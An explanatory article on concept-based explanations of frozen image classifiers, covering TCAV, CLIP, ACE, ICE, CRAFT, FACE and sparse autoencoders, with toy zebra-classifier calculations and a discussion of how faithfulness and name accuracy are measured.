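# Faithful or named: concept explanations of image classifiers

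## What is a concept explanation of an image classifier?

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a score for each class on a fixed list, such as "zebra", "fire engine" or "espresso". The class with the highest score is its prediction. Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks. Training on labelled pictures sets the millions of internal weights that determine how the network scores a picture, so nobody writes the scoring rules. A concept explanation tries to describe part of those rules in terms a person would use, for instance that a photograph got its high zebra score mostly from stripes and slightly from grass. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) defines concepts as abstract entities that people can understand, that many images share and that bear directly on the prediction.

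The more familiar kind of explanation is the heatmap, a coloured overlay that shows where in a picture the evidence for a class lies, but not what that evidence is. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (2025) explains that well-known methods such as Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients produce heatmaps by estimating each pixel's contribution to the prediction. A bright patch on a zebra's flank is equally consistent with a classifier that responds to stripes, to black-and-white contrast, or to the outline of a horse. Fel, Boutin and colleagues describe this limitation as having the "where" without the "what" in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (2023), and point to several user studies in which heatmaps fell short as explanations.

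### Encoder, head and concept directions

Concept explanations start by dividing the classifier into two parts. The *encoder* turns the image into a list of numbers, often several hundred or a few thousand, called *activations*. The *head* turns the activations into class scores. *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (Akash, Bhusal and colleagues, 2026) describes a common design in which the encoder first produces one list for each region of the image. The network then averages these lists, and the head reads only the average. For each class, the head usually multiplies every activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results, plus a constant that can be ignored here. A classifier is *frozen* if its weights don't change while somebody explains it.

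A single activation tends to respond to several unrelated patterns rather than to one recognisable thing, so researchers look for *concept directions*, which are fixed patterns across the whole list of activations. For example, the direction (1, 1, 0) stands for the first two activations rising together while the third stays the same. The *concept activation* is the amount of that pattern in an image or in one of its regions. Multiplying each direction by its concept activation and adding the results should give approximately the list that the encoder produced.

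Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025), in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, argue that many methods fit this template, whether people supply the concepts or an algorithm finds them, and that the methods differ in how they choose the directions. The concept activations are typically zero or positive, so an image can have a lot of stripe or none, but not a negative amount.

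*Concept importance* is a separate quantity that measures how much a concept contributes to a class score. Fel and colleagues give the example of a St Bernard photograph, where a "grass" direction may be needed to describe the activations but the "St Bernard" score may hardly depend on it.

### A worked example

Take a toy classifier whose encoder outputs only three activations. Its head computes the zebra score with the weights (2, 1, 0). One photograph has the activations (3, 4, 1), so its zebra score is

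2 × 3 + 1 × 4 + 0 × 1 = 10.

Suppose there are two concept directions, d1 = (1, 1, 0) with the name "stripes" and d2 = (0, 1, 1) with the name "grass". Three units of d1 and one unit of d2 rebuild the photograph's activations exactly:

3 × (1, 1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1, 1) = (3, 4, 1).

One unit of d1 adds 2 + 1 = 3 points to the zebra score, and one unit of d2 adds 1 point. The score of 10 splits as follows.

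| Concept | Direction | Concept activation | Zebra score per unit | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stripes | (1, 1, 0) | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| grass | (0, 1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| both together | | | | 10 |

The concepts' contributions add up to the score because the head is a weighted sum. Fel and colleagues use the same fact to prove that, at the last layer before the scores, several standard measures of importance rank the concepts in the best possible order. If the network is cut earlier, the head includes every layer after the cut and is no longer a weighted sum, so the contributions need not add up to the score.

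The split also relies on the two directions rebuilding the activations exactly. In every mixture of d1 and d2, the middle number equals the sum of the outer two. The activations (3, 5, 1) break that pattern, so no mixture matches them, and a score calculated from stripes and grass alone can differ from the real score. With hundreds of activations and perhaps 25 concepts, the concepts usually can't rebuild the activations exactly.

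A concept's importance depends on the head as well as the image. If the same classifier had a "meadow" class with the weights (0, 0, 2), the photograph would still contain three units of stripes and one of grass, but stripes would contribute nothing to the meadow score and grass would supply all 2 points.

A person or some other system has to attach the word "stripes" to the numbers (1, 1, 0), and that word could be wrong even though every sum above is correct.

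### TCAV: testing a concept from examples

One way to get a direction with a name is to choose the name first and then find a direction for it. Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) takes this approach. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues introduced it in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, which appeared as a preprint in 2017 and as a conference paper in 2018. Fel and colleagues credit TCAV as the first concept-based approach to the internal states of neural networks.

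A user who wants to know whether stripes matter to the zebra score collects pictures of striped things and a batch of random pictures. In one test, 30 pictures per concept were enough. The encoder turns both sets into activations, and a simple linear classifier learns to separate them. The direction at right angles to the dividing boundary, pointing towards the striped side, becomes the concept direction. For each zebra photograph TCAV then measures how fast the zebra score would rise if the activations moved a small step along that direction. In symbols, this sensitivity is

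S = ∇h(a) · v,

where a stands for the photograph's activations, h for the function that turns activations into the zebra score, and v for the concept direction scaled to length 1. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which S is above zero.

Even a random set of pictures yields a direction, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with new random pictures each time. They drop a concept unless its TCAV scores differ reliably from 0.5. In GoogLeNet, then a widely used classifier, this check removed a spuriously high result for "dotted" on the zebra class, and "striped" scored highest in the runs that passed. Some findings were less welcome; for example, the concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron".

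They also tested TCAV on networks where they could check which concept mattered more, the image or the caption. They trained the networks on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each picture, and varied how reliable the captions were. Then they tested the networks on pictures without captions. A network that stayed accurate must have relied on the image, and one that failed must have relied on the caption. TCAV scores closely matched these results. Fifty people who tried to judge from heatmaps which concept mattered more were right 52% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%, and they were about as confident when wrong as when right. Three classes and two kinds of heatmap are too few to judge heatmaps in general, but the experiment shows that people can look at a plausible heatmap and still not know which of two concepts mattered more to the network.

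Such a result can help an expert see what to correct in a model. One network graded diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs of the retina, and it often rated mild cases as moderate. TCAV gave a fairly high score on the mild grade to a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with a more severe grade. The doctor who reviewed the result said she would like the model to give that sign less weight for mild cases.

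TCAV covers only the concepts someone thinks to test, and its numbers do not add up to the class score. The toy classifier's weights, for example, are the same for every image, so its zebra score always rises along d1 and along d2. If TCAV found these two directions, "stripes" and "grass" would both get the maximum TCAV score of 1, although stripes supply nine tenths of the photograph's score. Kim and colleagues note that their score uses only the sign of the sensitivity and that one could use its size instead.

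### CLIP: scoring any phrase against an image

Collecting example pictures for every concept is slow, so much later work uses CLIP, a model from OpenAI, instead. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which output lists of numbers of the same length. Training used batches of 32,768 pairs and adjusted both encoders so that each image's list pointed in nearly the same direction as the list for its own text, and away from the lists for the other texts in the batch. Cosine similarity measures this agreement, and is 1 for two lists that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. The trained model can score how well a picture matches a phrase such as "a photo of black and white stripes" without any labelled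 examples of stripes. To classify a picture, CLIP compares it with a phrase for each class and predicts the class whose phrase matches best. On ImageNet, a standard benchmark with 1.28 million training photographs, CLIP equalled the accuracy of the original ResNet-50, a standard classifier, without training on any of those photographs.

CLIP is useful for concept explanations because it can score an image against any concept that can be put into words. But the score comes from CLIP's own encoders, and the classifier being explained is usually a different network. A high CLIP score for stripes is therefore evidence that the image contains stripes, but not that the classifier's zebra score depended on them.

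### Named, faithful, unchanged

Someone who already uses a classifier could reasonably want three things from an explanation of it. The concepts should have names, since otherwise people have to study each one and guess what it stands for. The explanation should be faithful. And the classifier should stay unchanged, because an explanation of a rebuilt classifier describes the rebuilt version rather than the original. Kim and colleagues had already argued that building a new, more transparent model is a costly option for people whose present model works well. Akash and colleagues set out all three requirements together and claim that no earlier method met all three.

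Researchers use "faithful" for two different properties. In *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2025), Kumar and Ahuja call an explanation faithful if it matches what the classifier computes. They make this exact with a *surrogate*, a rule that turns the explanation back into class scores. An explanation is completely faithful if the surrogate reproduces the classifier's scores on every possible image, and the gap between the two sets of scores measures how far it falls short. Adding up the contributions in the zebra table is one such surrogate, and for that one photograph and class the gap is zero. *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations* (2024) uses the same general meaning but measures faithfulness by disturbing a concept inside the network and recording how much the output changes.

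In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) use "faithful" to describe how well a concept's score matches the real concept. They call the step that produces the scores faithful if it minimizes the expected error against the true concept labels on the images of the task at hand. They note that this differs from related uses of the term. It is clearer to reserve *faithfulness* for the match between explanation and classifier, and to use *name accuracy* for how well a concept's activation matches whether what it names is present in the image.

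An explanation can be faithful without having accurate names, and vice versa. If we swapped the names in the toy example, so that d1 was "grass" and d2 was "stripes", the contributions would still sum to 10 and the explanation would be as faithful as before, but both names would be false. Conversely, a perfect stripe detector with no connection to the classifier would be accurately named but explain nothing about how the classifier arrived at 10. Testing faithfulness requires the classifier and images, whereas testing name accuracy requires an independent record of which concepts each image contains.

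Akash and colleagues claim that existing methods force a choice between faithful concepts and named ones. In their account, methods that analyse a trained classifier, often by factorising a large table of its activations, find concepts that do drive its scores but are labelled only "factor 1" and "factor 2". Methods that supply names do so by retraining or replacing part of the classifier. Concept bottleneck models, for example, first predict a list of named concepts and then predict the class from that list. TCAV does not fit this division well. It uses named concepts and leaves the classifier unchanged, but it needs hand-picked examples and does not fully account for the score. The faithfulness of unnamed concepts is also disputed, since Kumar and Ahuja report that many visually convincing explanations of this type are not faithful. Tests therefore need to check both whether unnamed concepts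 are as faithful as claimed and whether named concepts match their names.

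## How are concepts found in a frozen classifier, and why do they lack names?

TCAV finds a direction for a concept that somebody has already chosen. Post-hoc concept discovery instead takes a frozen classifier and a set of images, usually of one class, and returns concept directions that nobody specified in advance. The methods differ mainly in how they cut up the images and how they pick the directions. Most then calculate concept importance as a separate step.

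### ACE: clustering pieces of images

Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, automated the collection of example pictures, the most laborious part of TCAV. Their method, ACE, needs about 50 images of a class. A segmentation algorithm cuts each image three separate times, into 15, 50 and 80 pieces, so that the pool contains both small patches of texture and whole objects. ACE resizes each piece to the classifier's input size and records its activations at a late layer. K-means clustering groups pieces with similar activations, ACE drops the outliers, and each remaining cluster counts as one concept. TCAV then uses the pieces in each cluster as its example pictures and scores how important the concept is for the class.

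On Inception-V3, a widely used ImageNet classifier, the most important concept for "basketball" was the players' jerseys rather than the ball. Ghorbani and colleagues found jerseys in 48 of the 50 training images they checked, so jerseys were a useful cue for the class. They also pasted pieces of each class's four most important concepts at random positions on a blank image. For 20 of the 100 classes they studied, the network still predicted the right class for more than 80% of these collages. In those classes, at least, the network's prediction depends mostly on the pieces and little on their arrangement.

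ACE puts each piece in exactly one cluster, so a piece that shows striped hide against grass has to count as one or the other. It also discards some pieces, which makes it hard to work back from the concepts to the class score. The pieces have irregular outlines, so ACE has to fill the space around them with a fixed value. Researchers who developed later methods worried that this filling distorts the activations.

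### Factorising the activations

*Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors* (Zhang, Madumal and colleagues, 2020) introduced ICE, which replaced the clustering with non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF). *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) also used NMF, with different image pieces and a new importance score. These are preprint dates, and later papers often use the conference dates, 2021 and 2023.

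Suppose we have n pieces of images, and the encoder outputs p activations for each. Write them into a table A with one row per piece and one column per activation. NMF approximates this table as a product of two smaller ones:

A ≈ U Wᵀ

The user chooses the number of concepts, r, often 25. U has a row for each piece and a column for each concept, and its entries are the concept activations. W has a row for each encoder activation and a column for each concept, and each column is a concept direction. (The ᵀ means that W's rows become columns, so that the two can be multiplied.) No entry of U or W may be negative.

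For the toy classifier's two directions, d1 = (1, 1, 0) and d2 = (0, 1, 1), a table of three images could look like this. The first row is the earlier zebra photograph.

| Image | Row of A | Row of U (amount of d1, amount of d2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 4, 1) | (3, 1) |
| 2 | (2, 2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| 3 | (1, 2, 1) | (1, 1) |

To fit U and W, an algorithm minimises the squared differences between A and U Wᵀ, added up over the whole table:

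½ ‖A − U Wᵀ‖².

Finding the best pair of tables is computationally intractable in general. But if one table is fixed, finding the best version of the other is a standard, tractable problem called non-negative least squares. So the algorithm fixes W and solves for U, then fixes U and solves for W, and repeats until the error stops falling. It ends at a local minimum, where no small change to the tables would reduce the error. Which local minimum it reaches can depend on the starting point.

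Explaining a new image takes only half of this procedure, because W stays fixed. The encoder produces the image's activations, and non-negative least squares finds the amounts of each direction that come closest to them. No mixture of d1 and d2 can match the earlier activations (3, 5, 1). The closest has 3.33 units of d1 and 1.33 of d2, which gives (3.33, 4.67, 1.33). The concepts therefore account for a zebra score of 11.33, while the classifier's score is 11. The remaining −0.33 comes from the part of the activations that the concepts missed.

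Zhang and colleagues write this split out for any head that takes a weighted sum of averaged activations. If c stands for the head's weights for a class, wⱼ for the direction of concept j, uⱼ for its average activation over the image, e for the averaged leftover and b for the head's constant, then

score = Σⱼ uⱼ (wⱼ · c) + e · c + b.

The term wⱼ · c is the score per unit of concept j. It is the same for every image, which is the main reason they recommend cutting the network at its last layer.

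ICE and CRAFT fill table A differently. In ICE, each row describes one position in the encoder's grid of regions, so each photograph supplies many rows, and the concept activations show where in the image a concept appears. CRAFT takes rectangular crops, enlarges them and averages each crop's activations into a single row. Many current classifiers are trained on crops, so this avoids ACE's artificial filling. CRAFT also selects images by the classifier's prediction rather than their true label, because images misclassified as zebras are part of how the classifier uses the class "zebra".

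Fel and colleagues criticise ICE for treating grass at the top of an image as a different concept from grass at the bottom. This criticism is hard to reconcile with the factorisation Zhang and colleagues describe, in which all positions in an image share the same set of directions.

NMF is used because it is a compromise between K-means and principal component analysis (PCA), and its purely additive concepts are easier to read as parts of an image. In their 2023 comparison, Fel and colleagues showed that all three methods minimise the same error under different restrictions. K-means allows only one concept per row, while PCA allows negative amounts but requires the directions to be at right angles to each other. On the activations of a ResNet-50, PCA had the lowest relative error at 0.54, followed by NMF at 0.57 and K-means at 0.66. But PCA's directions changed much more between different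 subsets of the images, with an instability score of 0.38, compared with 0.14 for NMF and 0.08 for K-means. PCA also finds directions of variation, so it can miss a dog's head if every image in a dog class has one.

### Recursion and importance scores in CRAFT

A classifier's late layers pull images of the same class together, so one concept can blend quite different things. If a concept looks like a mixture, CRAFT splits it into sub-concepts by taking the 10% of crops where the concept is strongest and running NMF again on their activations at an earlier layer.

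To check whether recursion helps, Fel and colleagues asked volunteers to find the intruder among five crops, where the other four came from the same concept or sub-concept. The 37 non-experts found it 61% of the time for concepts and 67% for sub-concepts. The 36 machine learning experts improved from 70% to 75%, which could be chance. In a second test, about three quarters of each group thought a crop fitted better with its sub-concept than with the parent concept. So recursion seems to produce tidier groups, although the gain in the intruder test is modest.

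CRAFT's importance scores come from a branch of statistics called sensitivity analysis. The method multiplies each concept's activations by a random number between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activations, passes them through the head and records the class score Y. It repeats this many times. The *total Sobol index* of concept i is the share of the variation in Y that would remain, on average, if every other concept's random number were held fixed:

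Sᵢ = E[Var(Y | all random numbers except mᵢ)] / Var(Y).

For the zebra photograph alone, Y = 9m₁ + 1m₂. The variances are in the ratio 81 to 1, so stripes get an index of 0.99 and grass 0.01. The order is right, but squaring exaggerates the gap, since stripes contribute only 90% of the score. A Sobol index therefore ranks concepts but doesn't measure their share of the score. It improves on TCAV by testing large changes as well as tiny ones, and it also captures interactions between concepts when the head isn't a weighted sum.

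CRAFT can also trace a concept's activation back to the pixels, which gives a separate heatmap for each concept. In one example, a ResNet-50 classified a photograph of an astronaut on the moon as a "shovel". Fel and colleagues interpret the two most influential concepts as "dirt" and "ski pants", which people wear while shovelling snow.

### FACE: matching the predictions too

ICE and CRAFT choose U and W only to match the activations. They don't use the head until they score importance. Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025) argue in *FACE* that this is why such explanations can be unfaithful.

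The toy classifier shows the problem if we add a rival class, "horse", with the weights (0, 2, 1). The zebra photograph then scores 10 for zebra and 9 for horse, and the standard *softmax* formula turns scores into probabilities. We can then compare two reconstructions that are each wrong by one unit in a single activation.

| Activations | Squared error | Zebra score | Horse score | Probability of zebra | KL divergence |
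|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| original (3, 4, 1) | 0 | 10 | 9 | 73% | 0 |
| rebuilt as (3, 4, 0) | 1 | 10 | 8 | 88% | 0.08 |
| rebuilt as (2, 4, 1) | 1 | 8 | 9 | 27% | 0.46 |

The two reconstructions have the same NMF error, but one keeps the prediction and the other changes it from zebra to horse. An error affects the prediction more when it falls on activations that the head weights heavily. If those weights are large enough, even a tiny error can change the prediction.

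The last column of the table measures the change in the probabilities directly. If p stands for the original probabilities and q for those after reconstruction, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is

KL(p‖q) = Σₖ pₖ log(pₖ / qₖ),

summed over the classes k. It is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are identical. FACE adds it to the NMF error and minimises

½ ‖A − U Wᵀ‖² + λ · KL(softmax(h(A)) ‖ softmax(h(U Wᵀ))),

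where h is the frozen head and λ sets how much the predictions count compared with the activations. The usual alternating procedure no longer applies, so FACE adjusts U and W in small steps and resets any negative entry to zero.

Pinsker's inequality limits the sum of the absolute differences between p and q to at most √(2 · KL). This bound is useful only if the KL divergence is small. When Bhusal and colleagues tried different values of λ on 10,000 ImageNet images, the lowest average divergence was 0.302, and the sum of the absolute differences averaged 0.532. This means that about 27 percentage points of probability moved to different classes on average.

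The main experiments used 25 concepts per class and only images that the classifier had labeled correctly. The datasets were ImageNet, COCO (everyday scenes) and CelebA (celebrity faces). The insertion score is high if accuracy recovers quickly as important concepts are added, and the deletion score is high if accuracy drops quickly as they are removed. These are the results for ResNet-34.

| Dataset | Method | Activation error | KL divergence | Insertion | Deletion |
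|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (10 classes) | ICE | 0.296 | 0.359 | 0.908 | 0.484 |
| | CRAFT | 0.451 | 0.240 | 0.932 | 0.752 |
| | FACE | 0.497 | 0.220 | 0.969 | 0.891 |
| COCO (5 classes) | ICE | 0.308 | 0.596 | 0.883 | 0.632 |
| | CRAFT | 0.457 | 0.600 | 0.861 | 0.691 |
| | FACE | 0.462 | 0.458 | 0.971 | 0.894 |
| CelebA (4 classes) | ICE | 0.148 | 0.212 | 0.910 | 0.365 |
| | CRAFT | 0.498 | 0.110 | 0.953 | 0.604 |
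| | FACE | 0.375 | 0.021 | 0.971 | 0.635 |

ICE matches the activations best on all three datasets, but FACE matches the predictions better on all three, which supports the argument that matching activations and matching predictions are different goals. For the COCO class "train", CRAFT's reconstruction kept the right prediction for only 40% of the images, while FACE's kept it for all of them. FACE also had a lower divergence than CRAFT on a second network, MobileNetV2 (0.221 versus 0.400 on ImageNet).

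It is less clear that the KL term is responsible. When different λ values were tested on ImageNet, the average divergence was 0.302 for every λ from 10⁻²⁵ to 10⁻⁵. The KL term has practically no influence at 10⁻²⁵, so raising λ to 10⁻⁵, a value the team used in other ImageNet tests, made no difference to the average divergence in this test. Larger values of λ increased the divergence, which is unexpected because the term penalises divergence. Bhusal and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of matching probabilities over 1,000 classes.

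The starting point mattered a great deal. For the class "golf", FACE scored 0.39 on deletion when U and W started from random numbers, and 0.92 when they started from a standard decomposition of A. Some of FACE's lead over CRAFT could therefore come from the way it is fitted. The KL term seems to contribute too, since replacing it with a simple squared error on the scores lowered deletion on ImageNet from 0.891 to 0.824. The paper's results are not enough to determine how much of the lead comes from each. The team also didn't test whether people find FACE's concepts as easy to recognise as CRAFT's, which they list as a limitation.

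### Sparse autoencoders

NMF usually runs on one class at a time, whereas a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can cover a whole dataset. An SAE approximates A by the same kind of product, but a small neural network, typically with one layer, calculates the concept activations directly. A further rule keeps most of them at zero at any place in an image. The TopK version, for example, keeps only the K largest. The dictionary of directions is large, often larger than the number of activations. Training works in batches, and the encoder's activations may be negative, which plain NMF doesn't allow.

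In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on several vision models, using all the ImageNet training images. One model, the general-purpose image encoder DINOv2, produced more than 250 million activation lists in each pass through the data. The SAEs rebuilt the activations much better than variants of NMF did. However, when the researchers repeated the training and changed only the random seed, they got a substantially different dictionary.

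They measured stability by pairing the directions from two runs as closely as possible and averaging the cosine similarity of the pairs. A stability of 1 means the two dictionaries are identical. The results below are for DINOv2 with 2,000 concepts.

| Method | Variation in the activations explained | Stability between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-NMF | 67% | 0.925 |
| Convex-NMF | 55% | 0.933 |
| Basic SAE | 84% | 0.710 |
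| TopK SAE | 90% | 0.542 |
| Relaxed archetypal SAE | 89% | 0.927 |

Fel and colleagues roughly interpret a stability of about 0.5 as meaning that half of the concepts reappear in a new run and the other half are new. But this figure is an average, and it could also result from every concept shifting by a moderate amount. Either way, the instability is a problem for anyone who wants to explain a classifier. In their example for the class "rabbit", the second most important concept in one run had no good counterpart in the other, where the closest match had a cosine similarity of 0.58.

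The archetypal SAE improves stability by requiring every direction to be a weighted average of activations from real images. Using all the activations would be far too slow, so the method first condenses them to 32,000 typical points. The relaxed version also lets each direction stray slightly from these averages. As the table shows, this makes the directions as stable as those of the NMF variants, with almost no loss in reconstruction quality.

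The archetypal SAEs also did better in a test with known answers. The researchers made collages of four objects, such as different gems, and checked whether each kind of object got its own concept. On ResNet-50 activations, accuracy was 96% for the relaxed archetypal SAE and about 82% for the TopK SAE. The setting was favorable, though, because the dictionary had exactly as many concepts as there were kinds of object.

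Another test compares the dictionary's directions with the weights in a classifier's head. For each class, it finds the direction that agrees best with the class's weights. On ResNet-50, the average agreement was at most 0.33 for the TopK SAE and about 0.62 for the best relaxed archetypal SAE. A higher number means that the dictionary contains directions closer to those the head uses. But a direction that agreed perfectly with the zebra weights would just be a zebra detector, so citing it would do little to explain a high zebra score.

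### Where the names would have to come from

None of these procedures uses any words apart from the class label. NMF factors a table of numbers into two others, and FACE adds the head, which is also made of numbers. The order of the concepts has no meaning either, because swapping two columns of U and the same two columns of W leaves their product unchanged. "Concept 7" is the seventh column, and concept 7 for zebras is unrelated to concept 7 for horses.

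Someone therefore has to look at the crops that activate a concept most strongly and decide what they have in common. Fel and colleagues did this for the class "chain saw" and wrote that the concepts "seem to be" the engine, the blade, a human head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk. Their caution is appropriate. The DINOv2 dictionary includes a concept that its discoverers call "barber" because it is active on barbers but not on their clients. The same pictures might also fit "person holding scissors" or "person standing behind a chair", and the dictionary provides no basis for choosing among these descriptions.

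Ghorbani and colleagues tested how well people agree on such labels. Given six image pieces, participants found the one that didn't belong 99% of the time, slightly more often than with concepts that people had labelled by hand (97%), so the groups of pieces were clearly coherent. Then 30 participants described each concept in one word. On average, only 56% chose the most common word or a synonym of it. For one concept, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head". Although they saw the same pieces, their labels would lead to quite different explanations, one in which the classifier relies on people and another in which it relies on faces.

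The label may also not fit the next image. Akash and colleagues report that the same factor can highlight the body of an electric guitar in one picture and the fretboard in another. The direction hasn't changed, but different visible things can produce the same pattern of activations. Their method avoids the labelling step by deriving the concept activations from named phrases before fitting the directions.

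People can still use concepts that have no written name. Fel and colleagues showed participants CRAFT's concepts as pictures, then asked them to predict a classifier's decisions on new images. For a classifier that distinguished huskies from wolves, they were 1.53 times as accurate as participants who had seen no explanations. The ratio was 1.15 for a task with leaves and 0.87 for one with two species of fox, where the explanations made people's predictions slightly worse.

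### One photograph, two explanations

A more basic problem than the missing names is that the factors themselves may not be unique. Fel and colleagues mention in passing that the decomposition into U and W is "generally not unique", and the zebra photograph shows what this can mean for an explanation. So far its activations have been 3 units of d1 plus 1 unit of d2. Now replace d2 with the direction d1 + d2 = (1, 2, 1), and the photograph becomes

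2 × (1, 1, 0) + 1 × (1, 2, 1) = (3, 4, 1).

This reconstruction is also exact, and the zebra score is still 10. But one unit of the new direction adds 4 points, so the credit is split differently.

| Directions | Amounts | Contributions to the zebra score |
|---|---|---|
| d1 and d2 | 3 and 1 | 9 and 1 |
| d1 and d1 + d2 | 2 and 1 | 6 and 4 |

Someone who looked at example pictures might call the new direction "stripes on grass". The Sobol indices also change, from 0.99 and 0.01 to 0.69 and 0.31. The change is even greater for image 3 in the earlier table, with activations (1, 2, 1), which gets 3 of its 4 zebra points from stripes when d1 and d2 are used. With the new pair, the image contains no d1, and all 4 points come from "stripes on grass".

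The swap isn't always possible. An image with u₁ units of d1 and u₂ units of d2 can be rewritten as

u₁ d1 + u₂ d2 = (u₁ − u₂) d1 + u₂ (d1 + d2),

and NMF allows this only if u₁ − u₂ is not negative. The second explanation therefore works for the whole dataset exactly when every image has at least as much d1 as d2. That is true of the three images in the table. An image with 1 unit of d1 and 3 of d2 would need −2 units of d1, so a single such image would rule the alternative out as an exact solution. More varied images can help in this way, but discovery usually looks at one class at a time, and photographs of zebras seldom show grass without stripes.

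FACE's extra term doesn't distinguish between the two explanations. Both rebuild the same activations, so the head gives the same predictions and the KL divergence is zero for both. A sparsity rule on concept activations would favour "stripes on grass", because U then has four non-zero entries instead of five. The strict archetypal rule would favour it too, since no weighted average of the three images points in the direction of d2. Such rules can make the answer more stable, but they do so by preferring one kind of concept, and the classifier's score doesn't justify that preference.

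This matters when two methods disagree about a real classifier. For images that a ResNet-34 classified as rabbits, CRAFT's most important concept appears to be the head, while FACE's is the fur on the body. Bhusal and colleagues take this as a sign that the network relies on fur, because FACE scores higher on faithfulness. FACE's reconstruction matches the network's predictions better, which is a reason to prefer it, but even a perfect reconstruction can leave it unclear how much credit each concept should get, as with the zebra photograph.

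## How faithful are the discovered concepts?

The zebra photograph has two explanations that both rebuild its activations exactly and both add up to the right score. Explanations of real classifiers are rarely exact, so anyone who calls them faithful has to say how far off they are. Kumar and Ahuja give a general definition. Let f(x) be the classifier's scores for an image x, E(x) the explanation, s the surrogate that turns the explanation back into scores, and d a measure of distance. Then

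faithfulness error = average over images x of d( f(x), s(E(x)) ).

The average is strictly defined over every possible image, but in practice researchers use a test set. The definition doesn't specify s or d, and most of the disagreement about faithfulness comes from how they are chosen. Kumar and Ahuja reviewed the papers behind seven discovery methods and found a different measure in each. None of the papers compared its measure with the others.

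### Insertion and deletion tests

Many of these measures compare the classifier's predictions before and after some change, rather than comparing the classifier with a surrogate built from the explanation. A *deletion test* removes concepts in order of importance, and an *insertion test* starts with none and adds them in the same order. A good ranking makes the prediction change quickly, as with the scores reported for FACE.

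Both explanations of the zebra photograph rank d1 first. This is how its zebra score changes.

| Directions | All concepts | d1 deleted | Both deleted | Only d1 inserted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d1 and d2 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| d1 and d1 + d2 | 10 | 4 | 0 | 6 |

The pair d1 and d2 does better on both tests, although the classifier, the photograph and the rebuilt activations are the same in both rows. An explanation does better on these tests when it puts most of the credit on one concept. The best possible result would come from a single concept with the direction (3, 4, 1). Deleting it takes the score from 10 to 0 in one step, but it explains nothing because it is just the photograph's own list of activations.

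Vielhaben, Blücher and Strodthoff (2023), in *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)*, acknowledge that accuracy in their own deletion test would fall fastest if one concept covered the whole object, though such a concept would be no more informative than a heatmap. They plot accuracy against the share of pixels removed instead of the number of concepts, because methods differ in how large an area each concept covers.

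The tests also differ in what they delete. ACE paints the concept's pixels grey, while MCD fills them in from their surroundings. CRAFT sets the concept activation to zero, rebuilds the activations and passes them to the head. CDISCO, which uses singular value decomposition to find its directions, has one test that greys out pixels and another that sets some of the network's weights to zero.

Kumar and Ahuja consider all of these tests unreliable, partly because it is unclear how to delete a concept. Setting it to zero should remove all of that concept and nothing else. Suppose d1 does stand for stripes, and an explanation uses d1 and d1 + d2. Deleting d1 then leaves the activations (1, 2, 1), which still contain one of the original three units of stripes as part of the concept "stripes on grass". Averaging the prediction over plausible values of the missing concept would be more accurate,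 but it takes a lot of computation.

Their other objection is that deletion can produce images or activations that never occur in practice. If every zebra photograph contains stripes, none produces the activations (0, 1, 1). A network can behave unpredictably on such inputs, and its behaviour there may be a poor guide to how it treats real photographs. Kumar and Ahuja cite a study in which researchers changed a model's behaviour on unrealistic inputs to hide its reliance on an undesirable feature.

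This second objection is stronger for grey pixels, or for deletions at an early layer, than for deletions at the last layer, because a head that takes a weighted sum can't behave erratically. Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, prove that three ways of crediting a concept agree in this case: adding it alone, removing it from the full set, and multiplying its activation by the score's sensitivity to it. With d1 and d2, each gives stripes 9 points. A deletion test on the class score at the last layer therefore only repeats the contributions. It can't provide independent evidence that they are right or show what activations a real photograph of a zebra without stripes would produce.

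### Measures based on reconstruction

Zhang and colleagues evaluated ICE by rebuilding the activations from the concepts, passing them through the original head and comparing the result with the classifier's own output, without deleting anything. They measured the share of images for which the predicted class stays the same and the relative error in the score of the true class. For the toy image with activations (3, 5, 1), the concepts give a zebra score of 11.33 instead of 11, a relative error of 3%.

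Zhang and colleagues applied both measures to ResNet-50 classifiers for ImageNet and for a dataset with 200 classes of birds, and varied the number of concepts per class from 5 to 50. Reconstructions became more faithful as the number of concepts rose. PCA did best, with NMF close behind and clustering last. They suggest that people who can't accept any error could replace the classifier's final layers with the approximation. With 30 or more concepts, this would lower accuracy by 2–5%. The explanation would then perfectly match the modified model, but not the original classifier.

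Kůr and colleagues show that the error in the scores is at most a constant times the error in the activations. For a single class and a weighted-sum head, the constant is the length of the weight vector. The zebra weights (2, 1, 0) have length √5, or about 2.24. The reconstruction of (3, 5, 1) has an error of 0.58, so the score could be wrong by up to 1.29, but the actual error is 0.33.

When Kůr and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 at its last layer, the real error was also about a quarter of the limit. This ratio hardly changed with the discovery method or the number of concepts (5, 25 or 50). They found that reconstruction errors lie mostly in directions that have little effect on the head. That is encouraging for discovery methods, but a limit about four times the real error is not much use for certifying a particular explanation.

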